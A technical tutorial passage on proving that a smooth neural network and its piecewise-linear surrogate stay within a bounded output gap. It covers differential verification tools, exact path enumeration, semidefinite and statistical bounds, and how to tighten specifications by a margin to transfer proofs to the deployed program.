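The NeuroDiff counts are sums of the results that Paulsen and Wang list for each property. They state a lead of 53 problems, but their listed results give 47. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 517 may overstate VeryDiff's advantage, because α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, spent 80 percent of its time refining its bounds on individual neurons.

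By tracking differences, VeryDiff produced more proofs than α,β-CROWN, a much stronger verifier than the tools of 2020. Teuber and colleagues found that VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many of the pruned digit problems with the difference zonotope as without it. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit classifiers, 110 against VeryDiff's 62. VeryDiff is also not guaranteed to reach an answer, however long it splits. It gains little when the goal is to prove that two networks always choose the same label, which is a different property from having close outputs.

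### Different inputs and quantized copies

The two networks don't always receive exactly the same input. For example, the deployed program may round a sensor reading before using it. Starting every difference at zero would then be unsound.

Athavale and colleagues solve a closely related problem. Their tool, TwoSafe, runs one network on two inputs that differ by at most some amount r, and tries to prove that a confident classification of one input implies the same label for the other. For an input between 0 and 1 with r = 0.1, they write the two values as

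x = 0.5 + 0.45s₀ + 0.05s₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.45s₀ + 0.05s₂.

Both values can reach every point between 0 and 1, and their difference, 0.05s₁ − 0.05s₂, never exceeds 0.1. The encoding needs both shared and separate symbols, because a shared symbol alone would make x and y always equal, while separate symbols alone would lose the information that they are close. Since the two inputs may lie on opposite sides of a cut through the input interval, TwoSafe splits the range of a symbol instead, which produces slightly overlapping boxes.

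An earlier tool for this property had handled networks of only 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe handled an activity-recognition network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLU neurons in 1.4 seconds, for r = 0.001 and a confidence above 0.6. An ACAS Xu network took 182 seconds at a confidence above 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, but the run at 0.6 timed out after two hours. An engineer could use the same formulas for f and g, with r set to the largest rounding error in the input.

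QEBVerif applies differential verification to a network and its quantized copy. Like ReluDiff, it passes the difference between the two networks forward layer by layer. Athavale and colleagues explain that the quantized input determines the original network's input through a known scaling. Teuber and colleagues describe QEBVerif as sound and complete, but too specialised to apply directly to other kinds of networks.

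In a quantized copy the weights change as well, so the term (w′ − w)h comes back. Suppose the integer 127 represents a weight of 1 in the two-layer example. The weight −0.5 from h₂ to k₁ would then be −63.5, which rounds to −63 or −64, an error of 0.0039 in the weight. Since h₂ can reach 0.905, this error alone can change the pre-activation of k₁ by up to 0.0036, more than half of e. Rounding each neuron's output also adds to its e.

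### Smooth activations in existing tools

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff, VeryDiff and TwoSafe all handle ReLU networks, and the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff papers leave sigmoid and tanh to future work. DiffRNN (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2021) supports both functions. It compares recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and usually use sigmoid and tanh. But the two networks it compares share activation functions and differ in their weights, so it bounds ψ(z) − ψ(ẑ) and has no term for e.

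The closest work to this problem comes from encrypted inference, where engineers replace activation functions with polynomials. *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via LiGAR* treats the replacement as an equivalence problem between two networks and aims to guarantee a maximum output error. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) use differential verification to bound both the range of every neuron and the output difference between the original network and its polynomial version. Their method covers both ReLU and GELU, and both fully connected and convolutional layers.

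Kern and colleagues also show why proved ranges matter. Practitioners usually estimate each neuron's range from sample inputs and fit the polynomial on that range. Outside it, the polynomial's values quickly grow very large in magnitude, and a single neuron that leaves its range can ruin the whole output. On one image classifier, the researchers corrupted the output for about 47 percent of ordinary images by changing the images slightly. A piecewise-linear surrogate fails less severely outside its range because its outer pieces stay straight.

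No one appears to have published a run of any of these tools on a smooth network and its piecewise-linear surrogate. The tanh calculation above suggests that extending a tool to this case would only require adding a slope interval and one new symbol for each neuron. An extended tool should round its intervals outward, as ReluDiff does. The engineer should run the comparison before converting the surrogate to ReLU form, because after conversion each tanh neuron corresponds to 25 ReLU neurons instead of a single surrogate neuron.

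### When the method loses precision

Differential verification works best when the two networks are nearly the same. Large weight differences add a new error at every neuron, in proportion to the neuron's value, and Teuber and colleagues warn that these differences can reduce the method's advantage. A surrogate avoids this problem if it keeps the deployed network's weights, but not if it has been pruned or retrained.

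Large input regions lead to large bounds on the gap even when the weights are close. On the largest digit classifier, with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, Paulsen and Wang let every pixel vary by a fixed number of grey levels. A single pass of NeuroDiff proved an average bound of 0.20 with 3 levels and 1.30 with 8. With 8 levels, the sloping lines alone gave 2.39, the new variables alone gave 3.77, and using neither gave 3.80.

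For smooth activations, the width of the slope interval determines how much can cancel. If the slope can be anywhere between 0 and 1, then μ and ρ are both 0.5, and only half of each inherited difference keeps its symbols. The other half gets a new symbol at every neuron. These new symbols can't cancel each other, so their total can grow with every layer.

For the earlier random network with four hidden layers of 100 tanh neurons, the recurrence bounded the gap by 4,680e and spectral norms bounded it by 150e. With slopes between 0 and 1, a difference zonotope gives a bound of roughly 940e, or 5.7. If the region is small enough to keep every pre-activation between −0.3 and 0.3, the slopes stay between 0.9 and 1, and the bound falls to about 53e, or 0.32. On a wide, deep network, the zonotope bound can therefore be much looser than the spectral-norm bound over a large region and tighter over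 a small one. Both bounds are valid, so the engineer can compute both for every box and keep the smaller.

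## Other ways to bound the gap: exact solvers, semidefinite programs and sampling

Differential verification gives an upper bound on the output gap, but this bound can be several times larger than the true gap. Exact solvers can find the true gap between two small piecewise-linear networks. Semidefinite programs give another upper bound, and statistical methods give a guarantee for most inputs instead of all.

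### Two kinds of equivalence

Two networks are ε-equivalent on an input region if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in it. A proved upper bound below ε on the output gap shows this. Two classifiers are same-label equivalent (most papers say "top-1 equivalent") if they give the highest score to the same label at every input in the region.

Two networks with close outputs can choose different labels, and two networks that choose the same label can have outputs that are far apart. If one network scores two labels 0.501 and 0.499 and the other scores them 0.499 and 0.501, each score differs by only 0.002, but the networks choose different labels. Doubling every score changes a network's outputs but never its label.

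### Why an exact answer can take exponential time

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. Equivalently, deciding whether some input makes their outputs differ by ε or more is NP-complete.

Their proof turns any ordinary verification query into a comparison of two networks. Suppose the query asks whether a network N can output 5 or more. We build a second network that computes N(x) + d(x), where

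m(x) = max(0, 5 − N(x) + ε) and d(x) = max(0, 2ε − m(x)).

If N(x) is at least 5, m(x) is at most ε, so d(x) is at least ε. Otherwise, m(x) is above ε and d(x) is below ε. The two networks are therefore ε-equivalent exactly when N(x) is below 5 for every input x. A fast algorithm that always decided ε-equivalence would also answer every query about a single ReLU network.

Bounding the gap is no easier when the two networks have the same weights. Suppose they differ only in the activation function of one neuron in the last hidden layer. That neuron has an output weight of 1, and its two activation functions differ by ε or more only when the pre-activation is at least 3. The gap can then reach ε only if the pre-activation can reach 3, and checking whether it can is an ordinary verification query about the earlier layers.

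In practice, finding the exact gap can take as long as verifying the surrogate, or longer. Fast upper bounds such as the recurrence are still possible, but the result implies that, unless P = NP, they will sometimes be loose.

Teuber and colleagues proved in the paper that introduced VeryDiff that same-label equivalence is also coNP-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same function. This problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but it is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is two or more.

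### Joining the two networks

Any verifier for single networks can compare two networks if an engineer first joins them into one. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, place the two networks side by side and give both the same input. Each layer's weight matrix holds one network's weights in one block, the other's in a second block, and zeros elsewhere. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. For the two-layer tanh network and its surrogate, the joined network has four neurons in each hidden layer and output weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one network has fewer layers, it gets extra layers that pass values through unchanged.

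If both networks are piecewise-linear, a complete solver can find the exact gap by computing the largest and smallest outputs of the joined network, but it has to handle twice as many neurons. Verifiers that approximate also lose precision on joined networks, a problem that differential verification avoids. Differential methods are still improving. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits cases on the sign of the difference between matching neurons, but its method is still incomplete and compares two runs of one network.

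Mo and colleagues applied their method to a digit classifier with hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons and to a quantized copy of it. For ten images, the bound on the score difference, averaged over the labels, ranged from 0.42 to 0.83. After they retrained the copy to imitate the original, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.15.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines a full network and a small part of it, called a circuit, into one network that outputs both sets of scores. A verifier then checks that the two scores for the correct label stay within a tolerance of each other.

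Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, allowed only one network per query, so engineers had to merge the two model files themselves. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging stops a solver from sharing bounds between copies and produces a file that nobody deploys. In the new version, a query can name several networks and declare that two of them have the same structure but different weights, which lets the solver reuse its work. That declaration probably won't apply to a tanh network and a surrogate in ReLU form, because their structures differ.

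### Geometric path enumeration

Geometric path enumeration sends a set of inputs through a network at once. The set consists of all points c + Gα, as in a zonotope, but α ranges over a region P that is defined by linear inequalities and need not be a box. A linear layer changes only c and G. If a ReLU neuron's input can be either positive or negative over the set, the method splits P in two where the input is zero. The ReLU leaves the input unchanged on one side and sets it to zero on the other, so the result is exact.

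Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues extended the method to two networks:

1. Send the input set through the first network, which cuts P into pieces.
2. For each piece, go back to the original inputs, restrict α to that piece, and send the inputs through the second network. This may cut the piece further.
3. On each final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same α. Subtract them and find the largest difference with a linear program.

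For example, compare ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − 0.1) for x between −1 and 1. The first network cuts the region at 0, and the second cuts the right-hand piece at 0.1. The difference is zero up to x = 0, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.1 and stays there, so the exact gap is 0.1.

For same-label equivalence, only the last step changes. For each label, the method takes the part of the piece where the first network scores that label highest and checks that the second network scores no other label higher there. With ten labels, this takes up to 90 linear programs per piece.

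The tool, NNEquiv, saves time by approximating some neurons and splitting them only if the approximation is too coarse. This and other optimisations reduced the total time for nine comparisons from 54,390 to 1,553 seconds. The main competing tool was MILPEquiv, which encodes both networks in one mixed-integer linear program. Each time below is for one pair of networks.

| Comparison | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
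|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu and retrained copies, ε = 0.05 | 167 s, 327 s | both over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu and smaller copies, ε = 0.05 | 85 s, 109 s | over 3 hours, 320 s |
| Digit classifiers, ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digit classifiers, same label | 14 s, 95 s, 13 s, 707 s | 4 s, 4 s, 26 s, 386 s |

NNEquiv was faster on all four ACAS Xu pairs, which have five inputs, but on only one of the five digit pairs, which have 64 inputs. With two minutes per problem, it found counterexamples for 890 of 900 problems, while two versions of MILPEquiv found them for 305 and 315.

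The interval method ReluDiff was fast when the networks' weights differed by an average of 0.00009. On retrained copies, where the average difference was 0.48, it was slower than NNEquiv and timed out for small values of ε.

NNEquiv is weakest on nearly identical networks, because matching neurons cut the input set in almost the same place. This doubles the work and leaves very thin pieces between the cuts, which cause numerical trouble. In one case, a linear-programming solver returned very different maxima for the same problem. NNEquiv therefore discards a piece only after a solver using exact fractions confirms that it is empty.

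### When one of the networks is smooth

Joined networks and path enumeration give exact answers only if both networks are piecewise-linear. Comparing a smooth f with its surrogate puts tanh or GELU back into the query. The tool then has to enclose each curve between simpler bounds, so the result is an upper bound again. (A later section explains how to build such enclosures with slack variables.)

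An exact tool can still help if the engineer builds a second, much finer surrogate g′, because

|f − g| ≤ |f − g′| + |g′ − g|.

In the two-layer tanh example, the difference zonotope bounded the gap between f and g by 0.023. The outputs differ by 0.0069 at x₁ = 0.81 and x₂ = 0.47, so the true gap is between 0.0069 and 0.023. A finer surrogate g′, with breakpoints 0.025 apart instead of 0.25, has a neuron error of 0.00006 and, by the recurrence, is within 0.0004 of f. Computing the maximum difference between g′ and g exactly and adding 0.0004 gives a bound at most 0.0008 above the true gap.

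This requires 160 pieces per neuron in g′, so it is realistic only for small networks. The neurons of g and g′ also make many of their cuts in nearly the same places, which is the hard case for NNEquiv.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes an algorithm for comparing two piecewise-linear networks. It divides the input region into cells on which both networks are linear and returns the part of the region where they differ by more than ε. An engineer could use this to decide where g needs more pieces.

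### Semidefinite programs

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, use a semidefinite program to bound the gap between two networks directly. The program looks for small coefficients that satisfy

‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x₁‖² + γ₂‖x₂‖² + γ₃‖x₁ − x₂‖²

for all inputs in the region. The two inputs can differ, so the bound can cover a quantized network that rounds its input. If they are the same, the last term disappears, and the square root of the largest value on the right is a bound on the gap.

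The program represents each activation function φ by inequalities instead of its exact formula. One inequality bounds φ(s)/s between 0 and some constant. A function with this property is called sector-bounded, and its graph stays between the horizontal axis and a straight line through the origin. Tanh, sigmoid minus 1/2 and GELU are all sector-bounded. For GELU, the ratio GELU(s)/s equals Φ(s), which lies between 0 and 1. Other inequalities limit the slope of φ and so connect matching neurons in the two networks.

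The method assumes that both networks use the same φ, so it has no term for the neuron error. An engineer could add an unknown r with r² ≤ e² at each neuron, but the benefit may be small. In the two-layer example, the slope limits and neuron errors allow a gap of 3.69e, so no program that uses only those constraints can prove a smaller bound. The difference zonotope already gives a bound of 3.80e.

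Network size is a bigger obstacle, because for n neurons the running time grows as n⁶ and the memory as n⁴. The experiments used random ReLU networks with 10 neurons per layer and at most four hidden layers, and the largest comparison with a quantized copy took 88 seconds. At that rate of growth, an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons would take about six months. The bounds also loosened with depth, typically from about 4 times the actual difference with one hidden layer to about 20 times with four.

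### Bounds that hold for most inputs

Running f and g on sample inputs gives only a lower bound on the gap, but random samples also support a statistical claim. If an engineer draws 30,000 inputs uniformly from the region and every difference is below ε, then with 95 percent confidence the difference is ε or more on at most 0.01 percent of the region. This test works on networks of any size and on the deployed program.

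*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) avoids the risk of an unlucky sample by computing its bound without sampling. It uses differential verification to bound the difference between two ReLU networks above and below by linear functions of the input. It then treats the input as random and calculates a lower bound on the probability that the difference stays within ε. With a uniform distribution, this probability is the share of the region's volume where the two networks agree to within ε.

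The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality, which depends on the variance of the linear functions. An older method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on their range. In the paper's example, x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within ε with a probability of at least 13.9 percent, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6 percent.

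Both figures are far too low. The upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower line is above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.556, so the lines themselves guarantee 77.8 percent. The inequalities are more useful with hundreds of inputs, where this direct calculation is harder.

Tests of SimCert used pruned image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 neurons and allowed 30 pixels to vary. SimCert required agreement on only 99.99 percent of inputs, yet the radius it could certify was just 9 to 20 percent larger than that of NeuroDiff, which covers every input.

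A result of this kind can't support an unconditional proof. Suppose g stays below c − ε everywhere, and f and g agree to within ε on 99.99 percent of the region. Then f stays below c on at least 99.99 percent of the region, but it could exceed c anywhere in the rest. With five inputs, a box that spans 16 percent of each input's range takes up about 0.01 percent of the volume. A controller doesn't receive uniformly random inputs, so its inputs could enter that box and stay there, and an attacker could search for the box.

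### Which method to use

These recommendations are for a smooth network and its piecewise-linear surrogate. The sizes are rough guides.

| Network | Start with | If the bound is too loose | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller, with a few inputs and up to about 100 neurons | The recurrence or a difference zonotope | Add pieces, then compare exactly with a finer surrogate, using NNEquiv or a joined network | Every input in the region |
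| Mid-sized classifier, with hundreds to a few thousand neurons | Spectral norms and a difference zonotope, keeping the smaller bound | Use smaller regions around chosen inputs, add pieces, or try ECLipsE-Fast | Every input in the regions checked |
| Large network, such as a transformer | Spectral norms, though the bound will often be vacuous | Sample at random; SimCert is an option only for feed-forward ReLU networks | With sampling or SimCert, most inputs under the chosen distribution, which is evidence for testing but not a proof |

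## Tightening the specification by a margin

Once the engineer has proved an output gap ε, by whatever method, they make the specification stricter by ε and prove the stricter version on the surrogate g. The original network f then satisfies the original specification.

### The transfer lemma

Suppose |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every output coordinate i and every input x in the region, and let S be the set of safe outputs. The shrunken set S′ contains each output y such that y + r is in S for every error r with |rᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for all i. By the transfer lemma, if g(x) is in S′ for every x in the region, then f(x) is in S for every such x.

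To prove it, take any x in the region and let r = f(x) − g(x). Each |rᵢ| is at most εᵢ, and g(x) is in S′, so f(x) = g(x) + r is in S.

The proof doesn't depend on the layers, the activation functions or the method that produced ε, so the lemma also covers pruned and quantized copies. The condition must concern the outputs at a single input, so conditions on slopes or on behaviour over time need other arguments.

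For a linear condition c · y ≤ d, the worst error pushes every output in the direction that raises c · y, which adds Σ |cᵢ|εᵢ. The engineer therefore checks

c · g(x) ≤ d − Σ |cᵢ|εᵢ.

If the condition is 2y₁ − y₂ ≤ 5 and both gaps are 0.1, the limit for g is 5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 4.7. Some methods bound the Euclidean length of the error vector by ρ instead of bounding each output. The margin is then ρ times the Euclidean length of c.

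If a safe set has several bounds, the engineer tightens all of them. An output that must stay between −1 and 1 has to stay between −1 + ε and 1 − ε in the surrogate. If the specification allows alternatives, such as "at most 0.2 or at least 0.8", the engineer tightens each one separately, which gives "at most 0.2 − ε or at least 0.8 + ε".

When the gap f − g has different bounds above and below, the margin for an upper limit on f needs to cover only the upper bound, and the margin for a lower limit only the lower bound. On the smaller input box from the section on differential verification, f − g lies between −2.18e and 1.88e, so an upper limit on f needs a margin of 1.88e and a lower limit needs 2.18e.

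Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, proposed this kind of substitution for compressed networks. They joined the original and compressed networks into one to bound the difference between their outputs, and called the two approximately bisimilar, with that bound as the precision. They used compressed copies to speed up verification of ACAS Xu networks.

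### Margins for classifiers

A classifier keeps label i if score i stays above every other score. In the worst case, f's score for i is εᵢ lower than g's and its score for a rival j is εⱼ higher, so it is enough that

gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x) > εᵢ + εⱼ for every rival j.

This margin is often larger than necessary, because both scores depend on the same hidden neurons and so share many errors. Bounding the error in fᵢ − fⱼ directly is better. In the recurrence, this only requires replacing the two rows of output weights with their difference.

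Suppose the two-layer tanh network had a second score equal to k₁, alongside y = k₁ + k₂. The recurrence bounds the gap at 5.5e for y and 2.5e for k₁, and adding these gives a margin of 8e, or 0.049. But the difference between the scores is k₂, whose gap is at most 3e, or 0.019, so bounding the difference directly gives a margin less than half as large. The direct margin can never be larger than the sum if the same method computes both.

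### Three verdicts

The two-layer network with its single output y shows what can happen. With chords 0.25 apart, the recurrence gave ε = 0.034. To prove that f never exceeds 0.45, the engineer asks the verifier whether g ever exceeds 0.45 − 0.034 = 0.416. The largest value of g on the region is 0.3734, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.665, so the check passes. (The largest value of f is 0.377, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.59. The engineer wouldn't normally know this, but it lets us check the verdicts.)

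In general, a limit c leads to one of three verdicts:

- Proved: g never exceeds c − ε, so f never exceeds c.
- Refuted: g exceeds c + ε at some input, so f exceeds c at the same input.
- Undecided: the largest value of g is above c − ε but not above c + ε.

| Limit c on f | c − ε | c + ε | Verdict | Is the limit true of f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.416 | 0.484 | Proved | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.366 | 0.434 | Undecided | Yes |
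| 0.37 | 0.336 | 0.404 | Undecided | No |
| 0.33 | 0.296 | 0.364 | Refuted | No |

With this ε, the lowest limit the engineer can prove is about 0.407. The smooth network meets the 0.40 limit with 0.023 to spare, but the check fails because g does not stay below 0.366.

Running f on the verifier's counterexample can settle an undecided case. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.665, f outputs 0.3738, which exceeds the limit of 0.37. The same input doesn't settle whether f stays within the limit of 0.40, because 0.3738 is below it. The engineer should calculate f with enough digits, or with interval arithmetic, to be sure which side of the limit the output is on.

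The counterexample should also be run on the deployed program p. If p violates the limit, the program has a fault, whether or not f violates it too. If only f violates it, rounding may have kept p within the limit at that one input, and p could still fail at a nearby one.

### Adding pieces until the case is settled

An undecided verdict means that ε is too large for the question. The usual remedy is a loop:

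1. Compute ε for the current surrogate.
2. Ask the verifier whether g can exceed c − ε. If it can't, the limit is proved.
3. If it can, run the counterexample on f and p. If f exceeds c, the limit is refuted.
4. Otherwise, ask whether g can exceed c + ε. If it can, the limit is refuted.
5. If the case is still open, add pieces to the surrogate and start again.

Step 4 matters because a verifier may return any input that breaks the tightened limit. At that input, f may be well below c, even if f exceeds c somewhere else.

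To see why the loop ends, let M be the largest value of f on the region. If M is below c by an amount m, then g never exceeds M + ε. The check in step 2 passes as soon as M + ε ≤ c − ε, which means ε ≤ m/2. If M is above c by m, then g reaches at least M − ε, and step 4 refutes the limit once ε < m/2. Halving the distance between breakpoints divides ε by four, so ε eventually drops below m/2 whenever m isn't zero. (This assumes that the verifier on g is complete and has enough time.)

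For the limit of 0.40, halving the chord widths once reduces ε to 0.0084. Since f stays below 0.3772, the new surrogate can't exceed 0.3772 + 0.0084 = 0.3856. This is below the tightened limit of 0.3916, so the check is certain to pass. For a limit of 0.38, the gap m between the limit and the bound on f is 0.0028. Three halvings then guarantee that the check passes, but they need 128 chords per neuron instead of 16. The number of chords needed grows as 1/√m.

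It can be easier to tighten the bound on the gap than to add pieces to the surrogate. The difference zonotope gave a bound of 0.023 for the original surrogate, so f stays within the limit of 0.40 wherever g is at most 0.377. Since g never exceeds 0.3734, this proves the limit for the whole region. The engineer can also drop the inputs where g is at most c − ε, because f is already safe there, and compute a new ε for only the rest of the region.

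Schwartz and colleagues credit an early version of the loop to Pulina and Tacchella, who divided each activation function's inputs into intervals of equal width and reduced the width whenever a proof failed. Schwartz and colleagues note that their method could do the same by gradually allowing more pieces in total, but they didn't build this.

If M equals c exactly, the loop can run forever. This equality sometimes results from the network's design. For example, a tanh network without biases outputs exactly 0 when every input is 0, so a requirement that its output never be negative has no slack at that point. A method that always recognised such cases would turn the loop into a complete verifier for smooth networks. Whether one exists for tanh and sigmoid is an open question, which Isac and colleagues linked to Tarski's problem.

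### The same idea in δ-complete solvers

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) describes a general form of this trade-off. It considers formulas whose variables lie in bounded intervals and whose conditions are equations F(x) = 0. An inequality becomes an equation with an added slack variable. The δ-weakening of a formula replaces each equation with |F(x)| ≤ δ. A δ-complete procedure always stops and correctly returns either "unsat", meaning the formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning the weakened formula has one. If both are true, it may return either.

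Exact procedures can't exist for every formula that contains the sine function, but δ-complete ones can. For a single equation, the argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a grid so fine that F changes by less than δ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point.
2. Compute F at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in magnitude, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the answer is δ-sat.
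4. Otherwise, every true value on the grid is at least 3δ/8 in magnitude. Between grid points F is then at least δ/8 from zero, so the answer is unsat.

One round of the surrogate check gives an answer of the same kind, with δ = 2ε. Take the query "does f exceed c anywhere?" If g never exceeds c − ε, the answer is no. If g exceeds c − ε at some x, then f exceeds c − 2ε there, so the query weakened by δ has a solution. An exact verifier for piecewise-linear networks, combined with a proved bound ε on the gap between f and g, is therefore a δ-complete procedure for the smooth network.

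Gao and colleagues argue that δ-sat is a useful answer for safety checks because, if a tiny perturbation would make a system unsafe, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This is persuasive when δ is smaller than the errors the system will face anyway. In the example, δ is 0.068, and treating δ-sat as a failure would reject a network that meets the limit of 0.40 with a third of δ to spare.

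Solvers of this type can also work on f without a surrogate. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes one, dReal, which also produces proofs that a theorem prover can check. The method that Gao and colleagues analyse starts with a box containing all possible solutions. It uses interval arithmetic to cut away parts that can't contain a solution, and splits the box when it can't cut any more. It returns unsat if nothing is left and δ-sat if a small enough box remains. For sigmoid networks, *Verisig* obtains δ-decidability differently, by rewriting the network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps.

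The value of δ depends on how the engineer writes the query. If the formula has one equation for each hidden neuron, the weakening allows an error of δ at each neuron. In the two-layer network, those errors could move the output by 5.5δ, in addition to the δ allowed on the output condition. A δ-sat answer with δ = 0.001 may therefore describe an output that is 0.0065 inside the limit.

### A published transfer theorem for pruned networks

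Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the lemma to pruning in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Quantum Optimization*, an earlier version of their paper on Ising solvers. Here f is the original classifier and g is a copy with some weights set to zero, which gives the solver a smaller problem. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks anywhere in the perturbation region, the correct label's lead over its strongest rival differs by at most 2τ, since one score can fall by τ while the other rises by τ.

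If Φ stands for the smallest lead over the region, the theorem is

Φ_g − 2τ ≤ Φ_f ≤ Φ_g + 2τ.

The verifier needs only bounds on Φ_g, not its exact value. A lower bound above 2τ proves that f is robust, an upper bound of −2τ or less proves that it isn't, and anything else leaves the case undecided. Over a test set, these results bound the share of images on which f is robust. If the verifier proves that f is robust on 80 of 100 images and not robust on 5, the share is between 80 and 95 percent.

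For activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1, such as ReLU and tanh, Li and colleagues compute τ from the formula

τ = Σ (product of ‖W′ⱼ‖ over all later layers j) · ‖ΔWᵢ‖ · Hᵢ₋₁, summed over the layers i.

W′ⱼ is a pruned weight matrix, ΔWᵢ contains the weights removed from layer i, and ‖·‖ is the largest absolute row sum. Hᵢ₋₁ bounds the values entering layer i. The formula has the same structure as the recurrence, with ‖ΔWᵢ‖Hᵢ₋₁ in place of the neuron error. The bounds H have to come from the original network, although the weights W′ come from the pruned one. Taking both from the verifier's run on g could make τ too small.

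Pruning usually requires a much larger margin than replacing the activation function. If we remove only the weight of −0.5 between h₂ and k₁ in the two-layer network, the formula gives τ = 2 · 0.5 · 0.964 = 0.964. Tracking only the affected neuron tightens the bound to 0.5 · 0.905 = 0.453, which is still 13 times the surrogate's gap of 0.034. A pruned tanh network still contains tanh, so it needs a surrogate as well, and the two gaps must be added.

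The theorem is correct, but the paper's experiments don't test it. They compare ways of encoding the verification problem on small networks. On a sigmoid network with five steps per neuron, for example, the special-purpose hardware found as many vulnerable samples as a conventional solver at nine of ten perturbation sizes, and one fewer at the tenth. None of the experiments transfers a result from a pruned network or reports a value of τ, so they give no evidence of how often 2τ is small enough to be useful.

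### A budget for the deployed program

So far the margin covers only the gap between f and g. To cover p, the engineer adds a bound on the gap between p and f:

|p − g| ≤ |p − f| + |f − g|.

The error budget for the two-layer network assumes that the program rounds each input to the nearest 1/128, reads tanh from a table with 16-bit inputs between −4 and 4 and 16-bit outputs, and does the remaining arithmetic in 32-bit floating point.

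| Source of error | Size where it arises | Bound at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, chords 0.25 apart | 0.0061 per neuron | 0.034 |
| Tanh table | 0.00008 per neuron | 0.0005 |
| Rounding of the inputs | 0.0040 per input | 0.025 |
| Rounding in sums and products | below 0.000001 per operation | 0.00001 |
| Total | | 0.060 |

The tightened limit for 0.45 is now 0.390. Since g never exceeds 0.3734, the proof covers the deployed program. The recurrence uses only the slope of the true tanh and the largest distance between tanh and the table, so it works for the table even though the table's output jumps.

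The budget should include input rounding if the specification's region describes the physical quantity that a sensor measures. If the region describes the rounded readings that the program receives, the entry for input rounding is zero and the total falls to 0.035.

Halving the distance between breakpoints reduces the budget's total from 0.060 to 0.034. Further halvings reduce it little, because 0.026 of the total doesn't depend on the surrogate. For the same reason, adding pieces in the loop for p is certain to settle the case only if the true slack is larger than this fixed part.

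With an 8-bit table, the error of 0.02 per neuron becomes 0.11 at the output. Since f is only 0.073 below the limit of 0.45, the required margin is too large however many pieces the surrogate has. The engineer can look for a tighter bound on the gap between p and f, or include the table itself in the verification problem.

For ReLU networks, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, compute the quantization entry of such a budget. If differential verification gives too large a bound, their tool encodes both networks in a mixed-integer linear program to determine whether the error stays within the allowed limit. They tested networks of 310 to 4,890 neurons with 4 to 10 bits for weights and activations. In their small worked example, the largest error is 0.067 when both weights and activations are quantized but 0.044 when only the weights are, so a budget that left out the activations would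 be about a third too small.

The bound from Zhang and colleagues covers only inputs that the quantized network can represent, so the margin must account separately for the rounding of sensor readings. For classifiers, they bound only the score of the predicted label. To prove that the label stays the same, the transfer lemma also needs a bound on each rival score or on its difference from the predicted label's score.

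### Common mistakes

- Measuring ε on test data. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.665, where g is largest, f and g differ by only 0.0004. At x₂ = 0.59 they differ by 0.0064, 16 times as much. A test set gives a lower bound on the gap, and the lemma needs an upper bound.
- Proving ε on a smaller region than the specification covers. On Paulsen and Wang's largest digit classifier, the average proved gap was more than six times as large for 8 grey levels as for 3, so a margin computed for 3 levels would be far too small for 8.
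- Applying the margin in the wrong direction. An upper limit moves down and a lower limit moves up. For the single tanh neuron with a limit of 0.9, the chords' largest error is 0.082, so the correct check is g ≤ 0.818, which fails because g reaches 0.863. Adding the margin instead gives g ≤ 0.982, which passes even though f breaks the limit.
- Reusing ε after changing the network. Retraining, pruning or rounding the surrogate's breakpoints all change the gap, so the engineer has to compute it again.
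- Leaving out the solver's tolerance. Solvers that work in floating point accept small violations of their constraints. The engineer should add an allowance for this to the margin, or check the final answer in exact arithmetic.

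## Carrying the error inside the proof

A margin lowers the limit by the same ε at every input, even though the surrogate may be far more accurate at the inputs where the output is close to the limit. The engineer can put the neuron errors into the verification problem instead of computing ε, and let the solver find the worst combination.

### One error variable per neuron

In the surrogate, a neuron with pre-activation z outputs ψ̂(z). In the new problem it outputs

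ψ̂(z) + s, with −e ≤ s ≤ e,

where every neuron has its own free variable s. The solver searches over all inputs in the region and all values of these error variables for an output that breaks the original specification, with no margin.

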